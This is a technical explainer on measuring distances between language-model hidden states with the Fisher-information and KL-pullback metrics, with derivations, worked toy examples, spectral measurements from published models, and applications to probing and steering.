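# Fisher-information and KL-pullback metrics on language model hidden states

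## Why measure hidden states by their effect on the output?

A language model predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. To make a prediction, it turns each token into a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, and revises that list layer by layer. Researchers often compare hidden states to find out what a model represents or to judge how large a change they have made. They usually measure the distance between two hidden states with Euclidean distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between the corresponding numbers.

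Fisher-information and KL-pullback metrics measure the distance between neighbouring hidden states by how much the model's next-token predictions differ, regardless of how much the numbers in the two vectors differ. The underlying statistics date from the first half of the twentieth century, but their application to the hidden states of language models is recent, mostly from 2025 and 2026.

### From a token to a prediction

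Most current language models are transformers. A transformer starts by looking up a vector for each token, with 768 numbers in GPT-2 Small and 4,096 in Llama-3-8B. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, and each layer computes an update and adds it to each vector. Part of the update comes from attention, which brings in information from earlier positions in the text, and the rest comes from a small network that works on each position separately. The running total is called the residual stream. The hidden state, written $h$, is the content of the residual stream at one token position after a chosen layer.

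After the last layer a normalisation step rescales the vector to a standard size and multiplies each coordinate by a learned factor. The result is the final representation, $\lambda$. The model also holds one vector $w_y$ for every token $y$ in its vocabulary, the unembedding vector of that token. Multiplying $\lambda$ and $w_y$ coordinate by coordinate and adding up the products gives the token's score, or logit, $\lambda^\top w_y$. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

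$$p(y) = \frac{\exp(\lambda^\top w_y)}{\sum_{y'} \exp(\lambda^\top w_{y'})}$$

These probabilities make up the next-token distribution. They depend only on the differences between logits, since a constant added to every logit cancels out of the fraction. *FishBack* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a paper on changing model behaviour through hidden states, writes the computation from the chosen layer to the final representation as one function, $\lambda = f(h)$.

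The usual measure of how much a prediction has changed is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. If $p$ is the distribution before the change and $q$ the one after it,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_y p(y) \log \frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$$

This is the average log-ratio of the two probabilities over tokens drawn from $p$, measured in nats if the logarithm is natural. It is zero when the distributions agree and positive otherwise. Swapping $p$ and $q$ usually changes the value, so it is not a distance in the ordinary sense. Nielsen (2013), in *Cramér-Rao Lower Bound and Information Geometry*, reserves "divergence" for such measures, which may be asymmetric and may violate the triangle inequality.

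### Two changes of equal length

A toy example shows where Euclidean distance goes wrong. The model's hidden state has two coordinates and feeds directly into the unembedding, so $h = \lambda$. The vocabulary has two tokens, "cat" with unembedding vector (1, 1) and "dog" with (−1, 1). At the hidden state (1, 0), the logits are 1 and −1, so the softmax gives "cat" a probability of 88% and "dog" 12%.

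Adding (0, 2) to the hidden state raises the logits to 3 and 1. Their difference is still 2, so the probabilities don't change and the KL divergence is zero. Adding (−2, 0) instead changes the logits to −1 and 1, which raises the probability of "dog" to 88% and gives a KL divergence of about 1.52 nats. Both changes have a Euclidean length of 2.

Large models also have directions in which moving the hidden state barely changes the output. Many of them divide the hidden state after the last layer by its root-mean-square size, so doubling that state leaves $\lambda$ and every probability almost unchanged, even though it moves the state a Euclidean distance equal to the state's original length. *The Geometric Wall* (2026), a study of sparse autoencoders (networks that break hidden states down into candidate features), makes the general claim that states close in Euclidean distance may be far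 apart under an output-based metric, and vice versa. This claim follows from the mathematics; the paper uses the metric as motivation and does not compute it.

An output-based distance depends on which output is chosen, so "no effect" here means no effect on one particular prediction. *Predictive Geometry of Hidden Trajectories in Transformers* (2026) defines the visible changes of a hidden state relative to the logits at a chosen target position. Below the last layer, a direction that doesn't change the current prediction may still affect a later one, because attention lets later positions read the hidden state at an earlier position.

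### The same model in other coordinates

Euclidean distance also depends on how a network scales each coordinate. Suppose an engineer rewrites the toy model so that it stores the first coordinate at a tenth of its old value and the second at twice its old value. To compensate, she multiplies the first entry of each unembedding vector by ten and halves the second, which gives (10, ½) for "cat" and (−10, ½) for "dog". Every logit stays the same, so the predictions do too. But the change that had no effect on the prediction now has length 4, and the change that reversed it has length 0.2.

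The same can be done with any invertible matrix $A$ by storing $Ah$ in place of $h$ and having the next layer apply $A^{-1}$ first. In a transformer, the inverse has to be applied before the next normalisation step, which would otherwise respond to the stretching, and later layers have to either write their updates in the new coordinates or convert back first. Unless $A$ is a rotation or reflection, this changes the Euclidean distances between hidden states, even though the model's behaviour stays the same. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (Picozzi, 2026) builds on the fact that the next-token probabilities are the same in all of these coordinate systems, so predictive behaviour doesn't favour any one of them.

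This argument does not rule out that training puts useful structure into the particular coordinates a network comes in. Picozzi treats agreement between the activation geometries of different models as an empirical property of training. The usefulness of Euclidean distance is similarly empirical. It may work well in a given network, but the network's behaviour does not guarantee it.

### Probes, steering vectors and the need for a metric

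Two widely used techniques depend on a choice of distance, usually an implicit one. Both draw on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that high-level concepts such as sentiment, truthfulness or gender correspond to directions in representation space.

In probing, a researcher fits a simple classifier to hidden states to read off a concept. In *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, Park, Nief and colleagues (2026) probe the final representation $\lambda$. Their probe is a list of weights $\beta$ that gives the probability that the concept is present as $\sigma(\beta^\top \lambda + b)$, where $b$ is a constant and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1.

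Steering means changing the hidden state while the model runs, typically by adding a multiple of a fixed vector, $h \leftarrow h + \alpha v$. A common choice of $v$ is the average hidden state over examples that show the concept minus the average over examples that do not. Steering takes little compute but is often unreliable. Wang and colleagues collect the reported problems: a vector that works at one layer fails at another, its strength needs tuning within a narrow range, it changes unrelated behaviour, and on some inputs it has the opposite of the intended effect. They attribute these problems to the assumption that the space of hidden states is flat. The problems alone do not establish that, since a badly estimated vector would cause several of them too.

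A steering vector of this kind is a displacement, the difference between two hidden states. A probe is a different kind of object, a covector, which is a linear function that maps a displacement to a number. Both are lists of the same length, so one can add a probe to a hidden state, as a standard form of steering does.

The rewritten toy model shows the difference. A probe with weights (1, 1) reads the state $(a, b)$ as $a + b$. The rewritten model stores that state as $(a/10,\ 2b)$, so the probe needs weights (10, ½) to return the same number. When a coordinate of the state shrinks by some factor, the matching probe weight must grow by that factor. Suppose we now steer each model by adding its probe's weights to its state. The original model's state moves by (1, 1). The rewritten model's state moves by (10, ½), which is (100, ¼) in the original units, a much longer step in a different direction.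 The two models behave identically without steering, but the same steering recipe changes them differently. Park and colleagues call adding a probe to a representation a "type mismatch".

Turning a covector into a direction of movement requires an inner product, a rule that takes two displacements $u$ and $v$ and returns the number $u^\top M v$, where $M$ is a symmetric matrix. The squared length of $u$ is then $u^\top M u$. In the Euclidean case, $M$ is the identity matrix $I$. If $M$ has an inverse, the covector $q$ corresponds to the vector $M^{-1}q$, which points in the direction that raises the reading of $q$ fastest per unit of length. When $M = I$, this vector is $q$ itself, so adding a probe directly to a hidden state means using the Euclidean inner product. Wang and colleagues address the question of which $M$ to choose.

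A Riemannian metric assigns a smoothly varying inner product to the points of a space. The KL divergence between the model's predictions before and after a step defines such a metric on hidden states. For very small steps, the divergence is approximately half the step's squared length, so doubling the step roughly quadruples the divergence. In the original toy model, moving from (1, 0) by −0.1 along the first coordinate gives a divergence of 0.0022 nats, and moving by −0.2 gives 0.0093. Moving along the second coordinate gives zero. The matrix that defines this metric is called the Fisher information matrix. At the final layer, it is the covariance of the unembedding vectors under the model's current prediction.

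The KL divergence that a step produces also depends on the starting point. At (5, 0), the toy model gives "cat" a probability of more than 99.99%, and the same step of −0.1 produces a divergence of about a millionth of a nat, over two thousand times smaller than at (1, 0). A fixed matrix would assign the step the same size at both points, so it cannot match both figures.

The textbook definition of a metric, which *A Geometric Theory for Nonequilibrium Transformer Dynamics* (2026) follows, requires every nonzero displacement to have a positive length. The toy model does not meet this requirement because its idle direction has length zero. Interpretability papers tend to use a looser definition. For example, the glossary in *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (2026) allows lengths of zero. This matters in practice because a matrix with zero-length directions has no inverse, so $M^{-1}q$ cannot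 be computed without some modification.

### Where the idea came from

According to *An elementary introduction to information geometry* (2018), Harold Hotelling was the first to treat Fisher information as a metric, in the late 1920s. C. R. Rao reached the idea independently in 1945. In *Information and the Accuracy Attainable in the Estimation of Statistical Parameters* (reprinted in 1992), Rao considers a small change in the parameters of a family of probability distributions. The change shifts the probability of each outcome by some proportion, and Rao takes the variance of this proportional shift as the squared length of the step. He finds the distance between two distributions that are far apart by adding up the lengths of the small steps along the shortest path between them.

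The same paper proves that no unbiased estimate of a parameter can have a variance below the inverse of the Fisher information. The two results are related, because where neighbouring distributions are hard to tell apart, parameters are hard to estimate and distances under the metric are short. Rao also observed that the squared length does not depend on the choice of parameters. In 1972 Nikolai Chentsov proved that, up to a constant factor, no other metric on probability distributions has the required invariance.

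Shun-ichi Amari developed these beginnings into the field of information geometry. Amari (1982), in *Differential Geometry of Curved Exponential Families*, set out the metric together with a family of rules for comparing directions at different points. Later work applied the geometry to neural networks, at first to their weights. Amari (1996), in *Neural Learning in Structured Parameter Spaces*, argued that ordinary gradient descent does not follow the steepest path when steps are measured by this metric, and proposed the natural gradient, which does. Ollivier (2015), in *Riemannian metrics for neural networks I*, asked for norms based on "what the network does, rather than how it is represented as numbers", and trained networks using a metric propagated backwards from the output through the layers.

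Work on generative models of images extended this approach from weights to internal representations. A variational autoencoder compresses each image into a short latent code and learns a decoder that turns codes back into images. In *Latent Space Oddity*, Arvanitidis, Hansen and Hauberg (2017) showed that distances between codes can mislead, because two codes for different handwritten digits may be close together while two codes for the same digit are far apart. They instead measured a small step in the latent space by how much it changes the decoded image, which is called pulling the metric back through the decoder. This improved clustering in all three groups of digits they tested. The F-measure, a score of agreement with the true classes, rose from 78% to 94% for the digits 0, 1 and 2, and from 65% to 81% for 5, 6 and 9.

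That version measures distance between decoder outputs with the Euclidean metric, which suits decoders with Gaussian noise but makes little sense for discrete outputs. *Pulling back information geometry* (Arvanitidis, González-Duque and colleagues, 2021; conference version 2022) instead uses Rao's metric, now called the Fisher–Rao metric, on the distributions that the decoder produces. This construction covers categorical outputs, such as next-token distributions.

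*The Riemannian Geometry of Deep Generative Models* (2017) reports surprisingly little curvature in autoencoders for faces and house numbers, so straight lines in the latent space stay close to the shortest paths. The paper notes that it tested only one type of network on two datasets. Even if curvature is low, we still have to choose a flat inner product, because a flat space can count a step in one direction as twenty times longer than a step in another.

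*A Markov Categorical Framework for Language Modeling* (2025) brought the construction to language models in theoretical form, pulling the Fisher–Rao metric back to a model's representations and relating it to the curvature of the training loss. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise argues that the Euclidean metric ignores the structure that the output distribution imposes. Applications followed within months. Park and colleagues worked out the geometry's implications for probing and steering at the final representation, and Wang and colleagues extended the metric to earlier layers, where most steering takes place, in models of up to 8 billion parameters. By September 2026, *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (2026) had used Fisher matrices to penalise steering vectors according to how much they change the token distribution, and Picozzi had applied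 the pullback metric to knowledge editing, feature attribution and fine-tuning as well.

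## What is the metric at the final layer?

The model turns the final-layer representation into a prediction using only a softmax, so the covariance formula for the metric follows directly from the definitions of softmax and KL divergence. Park and colleagues point out that the formula applies to any vectors that define a softmax, including those in a transformer's attention mechanism and in CLIP, a model that matches images with text.

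### From softmax to covariance

Taking the logarithm of the softmax formula gives

$$\log p(y) = \lambda^\top w_y - A(\lambda), \qquad A(\lambda) = \log \sum_{y'} \exp(\lambda^\top w_{y'})$$

The function $A$ is the log-normaliser, the amount subtracted from every logit so that the probabilities sum to one. Distributions of this form make up an exponential family. Some models also add a fixed constant to each token's logit, which changes the probabilities but not the steps below.

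The gradient of $A$ is the average unembedding vector under the model's prediction:

$$\nabla A(\lambda) = \sum_y p(y)\, w_y = \bar w$$

Now let $p$ be the prediction at $\lambda$ and $q$ the prediction at $\lambda + \delta$. For a single token, the log-ratio of the two probabilities is $A(\lambda+\delta) - A(\lambda) - \delta^\top w_y$. The KL divergence averages this over tokens drawn from $p$, which replaces $w_y$ with $\bar w$:

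$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = A(\lambda+\delta) - A(\lambda) - \delta^\top \nabla A(\lambda)$$

The first two terms on the right give the rise in $A$, and the last gives the rise along the tangent plane to $A$ at $\lambda$. So the KL divergence is the height of $A$ above that plane at the end of the step. For a convex function such as $A$, this height is called the Bregman divergence. The identity is exact for steps of any size, and Park and colleagues build their geometry on it.

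For a small step, the height above the tangent plane depends on how sharply $A$ curves, which its matrix of second derivatives (the Hessian) measures. As $\lambda$ moves, $p(y)$ changes at the rate $p(y)(w_y - \bar w)$. Differentiating $\bar w$ therefore gives

$$H = \nabla^2 A(\lambda) = \sum_y p(y)\,(w_y - \bar w)(w_y - \bar w)^\top, \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) \approx \tfrac12\, \delta^\top H \delta$$

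The matrix $H$ is the output Fisher metric. For a step $\delta$, $\delta^\top w_y$ is the change in the logit of token $y$, and $\delta^\top H \delta$ is the variance of that change under the current prediction. A step is short under this metric if it raises the logits of all the likely tokens about equally, and long if it raises some and lowers others.

*Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* derives the same matrix from the definition of Fisher information. The proof starts from the derivative of $\log p(y)$, which is $w_y - \bar w$. This derivative is the proportional change in the token's probability, and Rao used the variance of that change as a squared length. Averaging the products of the derivative's entries gives $H = W^\top(\mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top)W$, where the rows of $W$ are the unembedding vectors.

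$H$ is also the curvature of the training loss with respect to $\lambda$. If the correct next token is $y$, the loss is $-\log p(y) = A(\lambda) - \lambda^\top w_y$. The last term is linear in $\lambda$, so the second derivative is $H$ whichever token is correct.

*A Markov Categorical Framework for Language Modeling* restricts its second-order expansion to predictions that give every token a positive probability. A softmax with finite logits meets this condition in exact arithmetic, though a computer may round a very small probability to zero.

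### Dual coordinates

The expected unembedding vector $\bar w$ provides a second way to label predictions. Park and colleagues write it as $\phi(\lambda) = \nabla A(\lambda)$ and call it the dual coordinate of $\lambda$. If $A$ is strictly convex, meaning that it curves upwards in every direction, each $\lambda$ has a different $\phi$, so one can recover $\lambda$ from $\phi$, and the two vectors describe the same distribution over tokens.

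When $\lambda$ moves by a small $\delta$, the dual coordinates $\phi$ move by approximately $H\delta$, so $H$ can serve as the inner-product matrix $M$ that relates displacements to covectors. Park and colleagues' dual steering method adds the probe to $\phi$ instead of to $\lambda$.

The dual coordinates are an average of the unembedding vectors with positive weights, so unlike $\lambda$, they always lie inside the region that those vectors enclose. A large enough step in a fixed dual direction leaves this region and reaches a point that does not correspond to any prediction of the model.

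### A worked example

Take a vocabulary of three tokens with unembedding vectors $w_1 = (1, 0)$, $w_2 = (0, 1)$ and $w_3 = (0, 0)$. The third token always has a logit of zero, and the two coordinates of $\lambda$ are the logits of the other two. At $\lambda = (1.95, 0.69)$ the probabilities are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The dual coordinates are $0.7\,w_1 + 0.2\,w_2 + 0.1\,w_3 = (0.7, 0.2)$, which here are just the probabilities of the first two tokens. The covariance is

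$$H = \begin{pmatrix} 0.21 & -0.14 \\ -0.14 & 0.16 \end{pmatrix}$$

The top-left entry is $0.7 \times 0.3$, the variance of a quantity that equals one for the first token and zero for the others. The off-diagonal entry, $-0.7 \times 0.2$, is negative because more probability for one token leaves less for the other.

For a step of (0.1, 0), the quadratic estimate of the KL divergence is $\tfrac12 \times 0.1^2 \times 0.21 = 0.00105$ nats. The exact divergence is 0.00104 nats, or 0.00102 with the two distributions swapped. The two directions differ only beyond second order, so the same matrix approximates both. The step changes the dual coordinates by (0.0206, −0.0137), compared with the first-order estimate $H\delta = (0.021, −0.014)$.

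At $\lambda = (4.58, 0)$ the model is much more confident, with probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01. The table compares the KL divergence, in nats, that three steps produce at the two points.

| Step | Predicted at (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) | Exact | Predicted at (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0) | 0.00105 | 0.00104 | 0.000098 | 0.000095 |
| (0.1, 0.1) | 0.00045 | 0.00044 | 0.000050 | 0.000048 |
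| (0.1, −0.1) | 0.00325 | 0.00315 | 0.000246 | 0.000232 |

The last two steps have the same Euclidean length, but at the first point, (0.1, −0.1) produces about seven times as much KL divergence as (0.1, 0.1). The step (0.1, −0.1) moves probability between the two most likely tokens, while (0.1, 0.1) makes both more likely by taking probability from a token that has only 10%.

The step (0.1, 0) produces about one eleventh as much KL divergence at the confident point as at the first point. The two matrices also differ by more than a scale factor, since the ratio of the second diagonal entry to the first is 0.76 at the first point and 0.51 at the confident one.

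Picozzi proves a limit on how fast $H$ can vary. If $R$ is the radius of the smallest ball that contains all the unembedding vectors, and $D$ is the KL divergence between two predictions, then no eigenvalue of $H$ differs between them by more than $6R^2\sqrt{D}$. (The eigenvalues of $H$ are the squared lengths it assigns to unit steps along certain perpendicular directions, the eigenvectors.) In the example, the limit is 2.3 but the larger eigenvalue at the first point is only 0.33, so the limit is useful only for predictions much closer together than these.

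### Directions that cost little or nothing

A direction $\delta$ has zero length under $H$ when the variance of $\delta^\top w_y$ is zero. Since every token has a positive probability, this happens only if a step along $\delta$ changes all logits by the same amount. Such a step leaves the prediction unchanged, however large it is. This condition depends only on the unembedding vectors, so the exact null directions of $H$ are the same at every $\lambda$.

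The second coordinate of the "cat" and "dog" model was a null direction, while the three-token model has none. Logit space always has one, the shift that adds the same number to every logit, but a model can produce that shift only if some direction in its representation space does so. *Latent Semantic Manifolds* notes that the rank of $H$, the number of independent directions with nonzero length, is at most the smaller of the number of coordinates and the vocabulary size minus one. Vocabularies usually have far more tokens than a representation has coordinates, so this limit does not force a null direction to exist, and one exists only if the differences between unembedding vectors fail to span the representation space.

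Adding the same vector $c$ to every unembedding vector also leaves $H$ unchanged, because a covariance does not depend on the choice of origin. This shift adds $\lambda^\top c$ to every logit, which does not change the softmax output. The dual coordinates shift by $c$.

**Confident predictions.** When one token has almost all the probability, $H$ assigns nearly zero length to many directions. The sum of its eigenvalues is the average squared distance of the unembedding vectors from their mean, with both averages weighted by the tokens' probabilities. This sum is at most the combined probability of the other tokens times the largest squared distance from the top token's vector to any other. In the example, the sum falls from 0.37 to 0.03 as the top token's probability rises from 70% to 98%.

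A longer step along a nearly null direction may still change the output probabilities substantially. At the confident point, moving by (0, 0.1) produces a KL divergence of only 0.00005 nats, but moving by (0, 5) raises the second token's probability from 1% to 60%. Moving along an exact null direction leaves the probabilities unchanged at any step length.

**States taken before the final normalisation.** In models that divide by the root-mean-square size (RMS normalisation), let $s$ be the state before this step, $d$ the number of coordinates and $\gamma$ the learned factors. Then

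$$\lambda = \sqrt{d}\;\gamma \odot \frac{s}{\|s\|}$$

where $\odot$ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. The metric on $s$ therefore gives zero length to the direction in which $s$ itself points. This null direction changes from state to state, unlike those of $H$. In practice it is only nearly null, because implementations add a small constant to avoid dividing by zero. The metric on $s$ also carries a factor of $1/\|s\|^2$, so the same displacement costs a quarter as much at a state twice as long. GPT-2 uses a version called layer normalisation that first subtracts the mean of the coordinates, which makes adding the same number to every coordinate a null direction as well.

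After the normalisation, the radial direction is usually not null. Multiplying $\lambda$ by 1.01 multiplies every logit by 1.01 and makes the prediction slightly sharper. The squared length $\lambda^\top H \lambda$ is the variance of the logits, about 0.49 at the first point of the example. Whether an experiment records the state before or after the last normalisation can therefore affect its results.

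A metric with null directions has no inverse, and nearly null directions make the inverse unstable. The usual remedy is damping, which adds a small positive matrix to the metric before inverting it. *Latent Semantic Manifolds* instead considers only the surface on which it assumes the model's actual states lie, and requires $H$ to give a positive length to every direction along that surface. This is a condition on the model that the formula for $H$ does not guarantee.

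### The spectrum in real models

The spectrum of $H$ is the list of its eigenvalues from largest to smallest, and it shows how unevenly the directions of representation space affect the prediction. The most extensive measurements come from a single-author preprint by Picozzi. The models are public, but the code and derived data are available only on request, so other groups could repeat the measurements by requesting the analysis code or writing their own.

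Picozzi computed the spectra from the 512 most probable tokens in each context, which held 90% of the probability on average, and rescaled their probabilities to sum to one. In models from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, the eigenvalues fell roughly in inverse proportion to their rank between ranks 2 and 80, so the 40th was about half the size of the 20th. A calculation with the full vocabulary gave the same fit over those ranks.

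If this pattern held exactly from the first eigenvalue on, ten eigenvalues would be at least a tenth of the largest, and a hundred would be at least a hundredth of it. But Picozzi found that the slope changed in every combination of model and context, with the eigenvalues falling faster at higher ranks, typically as the power −1.73 of the rank. The change came at higher ranks in wider models, from around rank 300 at a width of 768 coordinates to between 600 and 700 at 2,048.

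To count how many directions matter, Picozzi uses the effective dimension. With eigenvalues $\mu_k$ and a damping of $\varepsilon$, it is

$$N_{\mathrm{eff}}(\varepsilon) = \sum_k \frac{\mu_k}{\mu_k + \varepsilon}$$

Each direction adds nearly one to the effective dimension if its eigenvalue is far above $\varepsilon$ and nearly zero if it is far below. In the three-token example, the eigenvalues at the first point are 0.327 and 0.043, so a damping of $\varepsilon = 0.05$ gives an effective dimension of 1.3. The same damping gives 0.4 at the confident point. If the damping is instead 15% of the largest eigenvalue at each point, the effective dimensions are 1.3 and 1.4. The effective dimension therefore depends heavily on whether the damping is fixed or scales with the metric.

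#### Predicting the spectrum from token probabilities

The formula for $H$ sums one term per token, each of size $q_y = p(y)\,\|w_y - \bar w\|^2$. If the vectors $w_y - \bar w$ were all perpendicular, these sizes would be the eigenvalues. Picozzi predicts that the sorted sizes approximate the sorted eigenvalues anyway, which makes it possible to estimate the spectrum without computing any eigenvalues.

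The approximation fails in the three-token model, where the two largest sizes are 0.23 and 0.09 but the eigenvalues are 0.33 and 0.04. Three vectors in two dimensions can't all be perpendicular, so their contributions overlap.

Picozzi proves upper and lower bounds on each eigenvalue in terms of these sizes. The bounds are loose for real models because many likely tokens have similar unembedding vectors. The constant that multiplies $q_y$ in the upper bound would be 1 if the vectors were perpendicular, but its measured median was 14. In 56 spectra from seven models, the eigenvalues were much closer to the predicted values than the bounds guarantee. The typical ratio of eigenvalue to predicted value was 0.87 over ranks 8 to 64. These measurements therefore support the approximation more strongly than the theorem does.

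Picozzi developed the method on two model families, Pythia and GPT-2, then tested it on nine models from five others: BLOOM, GPT-Neo, Qwen2, Mamba and RWKV. The last two are not transformers. He fixed the predictions for 64 new contexts per model before computing the exact spectra. Over ranks 8 to 32, the median error for each family was a factor of 1.15 to 1.23. Across ten levels of damping, the error in effective dimension was between 2.7% and 5.2% of the maximum possible count.

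A spectrum with the same total but all eigenvalues equal gave effective-dimension errors six to eight times as large. Real spectra fall steeply, so this baseline is easy to beat, and the factor of about 1.2 is more informative than this comparison.

These predictions apply to a standardised form of the unembedding matrix. Picozzi subtracts the average unembedding vector, then chooses coordinates in which the matrix's columns are orthonormal. Stretching an axis changes the eigenvalues, so the effective dimension in these coordinates may differ from that in the network's own coordinates, where Picozzi applies damping in his intervention experiments.

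A further comparison separated the effect of the probabilities from that of the unembedding vectors. It covered 14 models from seven families, with 192 contexts drawn equally from Wikipedia, news articles and LAMBADA, a set of passages for testing word prediction. One version of the predictor used the actual distance of each token's vector from the mean. The other replaced the squared distances with a single average value, so that only the probabilities mattered. In all seven families, the version with probabilities alone predicted the effective dimension more accurately, while the version with actual distances better predicted how quickly the eigenvalues fall.

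So the number of directions that matter depends mainly on how widely the model spreads its probability. The faster decline at high ranks also comes mainly from the probabilities. Most of the extra steepness remained when Picozzi replaced the unembedding vectors with random ones but kept the real probabilities, and it disappeared when he also replaced the probabilities with an exact power law.

The directions that matter also depend on the context, and the spectrum alone does not show which they are. Picozzi grouped tokens with similar unembedding vectors to see whether one fixed grouping could replace the full vocabulary. The most probable tokens had to be alone or nearly alone in their groups, while less probable tokens formed larger groups. The fixed groupings he proposed failed in all six tests on new contexts.

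All of these models are small by current standards. They have at most 6.9 billion parameters, and those used to test new families have at most 1.5 billion. The results describe only $H$. At earlier layers, the spectrum also depends on the rest of the network.

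## How is the metric carried back to earlier layers?

A change to the hidden state at an earlier layer passes through many more layers before it affects the prediction, so a metric at that layer has to combine the output Fisher metric $H$ with the effect of everything in between.

### The pullback metric

The function $f$, which turns $h$ into $\lambda$, includes the last normalisation. A small step $\delta$ at $h$ changes $\lambda$ by about $J\delta$, where the Jacobian $J$ is the matrix of first derivatives of $f$ at $h$. Substituting $J\delta$ for the step in the final-layer formula gives

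$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} \approx \tfrac12\,(J\delta)^\top H\,(J\delta) = \tfrac12\,\delta^\top G\,\delta, \qquad G = J^\top H J$$

Wang and colleagues call $G$ the pullback Fisher metric and prove that this approximation's error is third order in the step size if $f$ has continuous second derivatives.

The squared length $\delta^\top G\delta$ is still, to first order, the variance of the logit changes under the current prediction. As at the final layer, $G$ is also the average outer product of the gradient of $\log p(y)$ with itself, where the token $y$ is drawn from the model's prediction. The gradient with respect to $h$ is $J^\top(w_y - \bar w)$.

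In the three-token model, suppose that the layers between $h$ and $\lambda$ double the first coordinate and halve the second, so $J = \mathrm{diag}(2, 0.5)$. Where the probabilities are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the metric at the earlier layer is

$$G = \begin{pmatrix} 0.84 & -0.14 \\ -0.14 & 0.04 \end{pmatrix}$$

A step of (0.1, 0) now moves $\lambda$ by (0.2, 0). The predicted KL divergence is 0.0042 nats (the exact value is 0.0041), four times what the same step produces at the final layer. The ranking of steps changes too. At the final layer, (0.1, 0.1) produces less divergence than (0, 0.1), but at the earlier layer it produces fifteen times as much.

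In a real network, $J$ also depends on $h$, because attention, normalisation and the feed-forward networks in each layer are all nonlinear. $G$ therefore varies with $h$ both because the prediction changes and because the remaining layers respond differently.

### From one layer to the next

By the chain rule, $J$ is a product of one Jacobian per layer. If $J_\ell$ is the Jacobian of the step from layer $\ell$ to layer $\ell+1$, then, as Wang and colleagues show,

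$$G^{(\ell)} = J_\ell^\top\, G^{(\ell+1)}\, J_\ell$$

The recursion starts from $H$ at the final representation and works backwards, with the last normalisation as one of the steps.

Each transformer layer adds an update to the residual stream, so $J_\ell = I + B_\ell$, where $B_\ell$ is the derivative of the update. The condition number of a metric, its largest eigenvalue divided by its smallest, measures how uneven the metric is. If $B_\ell$ never stretches a unit vector beyond length $\rho < 1$, carrying the metric back one layer multiplies its condition number by at most $\left(\frac{1+\rho}{1-\rho}\right)^2$. With $\rho = 0.2$, that is a factor of 2.25 per layer, or about 1,500 over nine layers. The true growth may be much smaller, since one layer can undo another's stretching. In the three-token example, the condition number rises from 7.6 to 53.

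A step is null at layer $\ell$ exactly when $J_\ell$ maps it to a null step at layer $\ell+1$. If $J_\ell$ is invertible, both layers have the same number of independent null directions. The normalisation inside each layer adds none, because it acts only on the input to the update while the original state continues along the residual stream. The last normalisation has no such bypass, so the null direction it creates has a counterpart at every earlier layer, which is the step that changes only the length of the last state. The number of nearly null directions, by contrast, can grow towards the early layers.

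### Why first derivatives are enough

The second derivative of a composite function normally includes the second derivatives of the inner function. For the KL divergence between the predictions at $h$ and $h + \delta$, the full expression is

$$\nabla^2_\delta D_{\mathrm{KL}} = J^\top H J + \sum_i \frac{\partial D_{\mathrm{KL}}}{\partial \lambda_i}\, \nabla^2 f_i$$

The divergence has its minimum, zero, at $\delta = 0$, so its gradient vanishes there and the sum disappears. Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Jacobian Scopes*, a paper on tracing predictions back to input tokens, conclude that the pullback is the exact Hessian at that point, yet can be computed without second derivatives of the network.

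In one dimension, for example, if a step $\delta$ changes $\lambda$ by $2\delta + 3\delta^2$, the divergence is roughly proportional to the square of that change, $4\delta^2 + 12\delta^3 + 9\delta^4$. The coefficient 3, which comes from the network's curvature, affects only the cubic and higher terms.

Picozzi checked the quadratic formula on 11 models with 125 million to 1.5 billion parameters, using small steps at a quarter, half and three quarters of each model's depth. Over 99 measurements, the ratio of measured to predicted divergence had a median of 1.000 and ranged from 0.948 to 1.224, with no fitted scale.

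*Predictive Geometry of Hidden Trajectories in Transformers* writes the Hessian of the training loss as $G + R$, where $R$ is the sum of the logits' second derivatives, each multiplied by the difference between the predicted and target probabilities of that token. When the target is an actual next token, $R$ usually remains because the loss has a nonzero gradient. $R$ is zero if the target is the model's own predicted distribution.

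$G$ without $R$ is the generalised Gauss–Newton matrix. *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* (2019) traces it to Schraudolph, who in 2002 extended an older method for least-squares problems. The matrix omits the Hessian term that contains the inner function's second derivatives, and the squared lengths it gives are never negative if the outer function is convex. Wang and colleagues prove that $G$ is this matrix for the log-loss with respect to the hidden state, whichever token is correct, because $H$ does not depend on the correct token. *Low Rank Based Subspace Inference for the Laplace Approximation* (2025) gives the same condition for the Fisher and Gauss–Newton matrices to be equal when the derivatives are with respect to a network's weights.

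*Predictive Geometry* describes $G$ as the dominant part of the curvature at low loss, because the size of $R$ is at most a constant times the distance between the predicted and target probabilities. For a single correct token, however, a confident prediction does not guarantee that $G$ outweighs $R$, because $G$ shrinks too. In the three-token model, with the first token correct, raising its predicted probability from 70% to 98% reduces the distance from 0.37 to 0.02 and the largest entry of $G$ from 0.84 to 0.08.

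In the paper's experiment, the gradient alone predicted a perturbation's effect on the loss for the actual next token about as well as the gradient and $G$ together, and $G$ alone did much worse. $G$ was a strong predictor of the KL divergence from the model's original prediction once the steps were large enough to produce a measurable divergence. $G$ measures how far the prediction moves, and a step of a given length under $G$ may raise or lower the loss.

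### Which output?

So far, the output has been the distribution over the full vocabulary for the token after the position of $h$. Choosing a different output changes which steps in $h$ leave the output unchanged.

**A whole continuation.** To include a step's effect on later tokens, one can use the distribution over whole continuations. The KL divergence between two such distributions is the sum of the divergences at each successive token, averaged over continuations drawn from the unchanged model. The metric is accordingly a sum of pullback metrics, one for each predicted position:

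$$G_{\mathrm{seq}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t J_t^\top H_t J_t\Big]$$

Here $J_t$ is the Jacobian from $h$ to the final representation at position $t$. A step is null under this metric only if it is null at every position of every continuation the model might produce.

Picozzi measures disturbance in a related way, by feeding the model the same continuation before and after a change and comparing its predictions along the text. When he wants one change to work for many prompts, he also averages the metric over four reference prompts. A step then has zero length only if it has zero length for all four.

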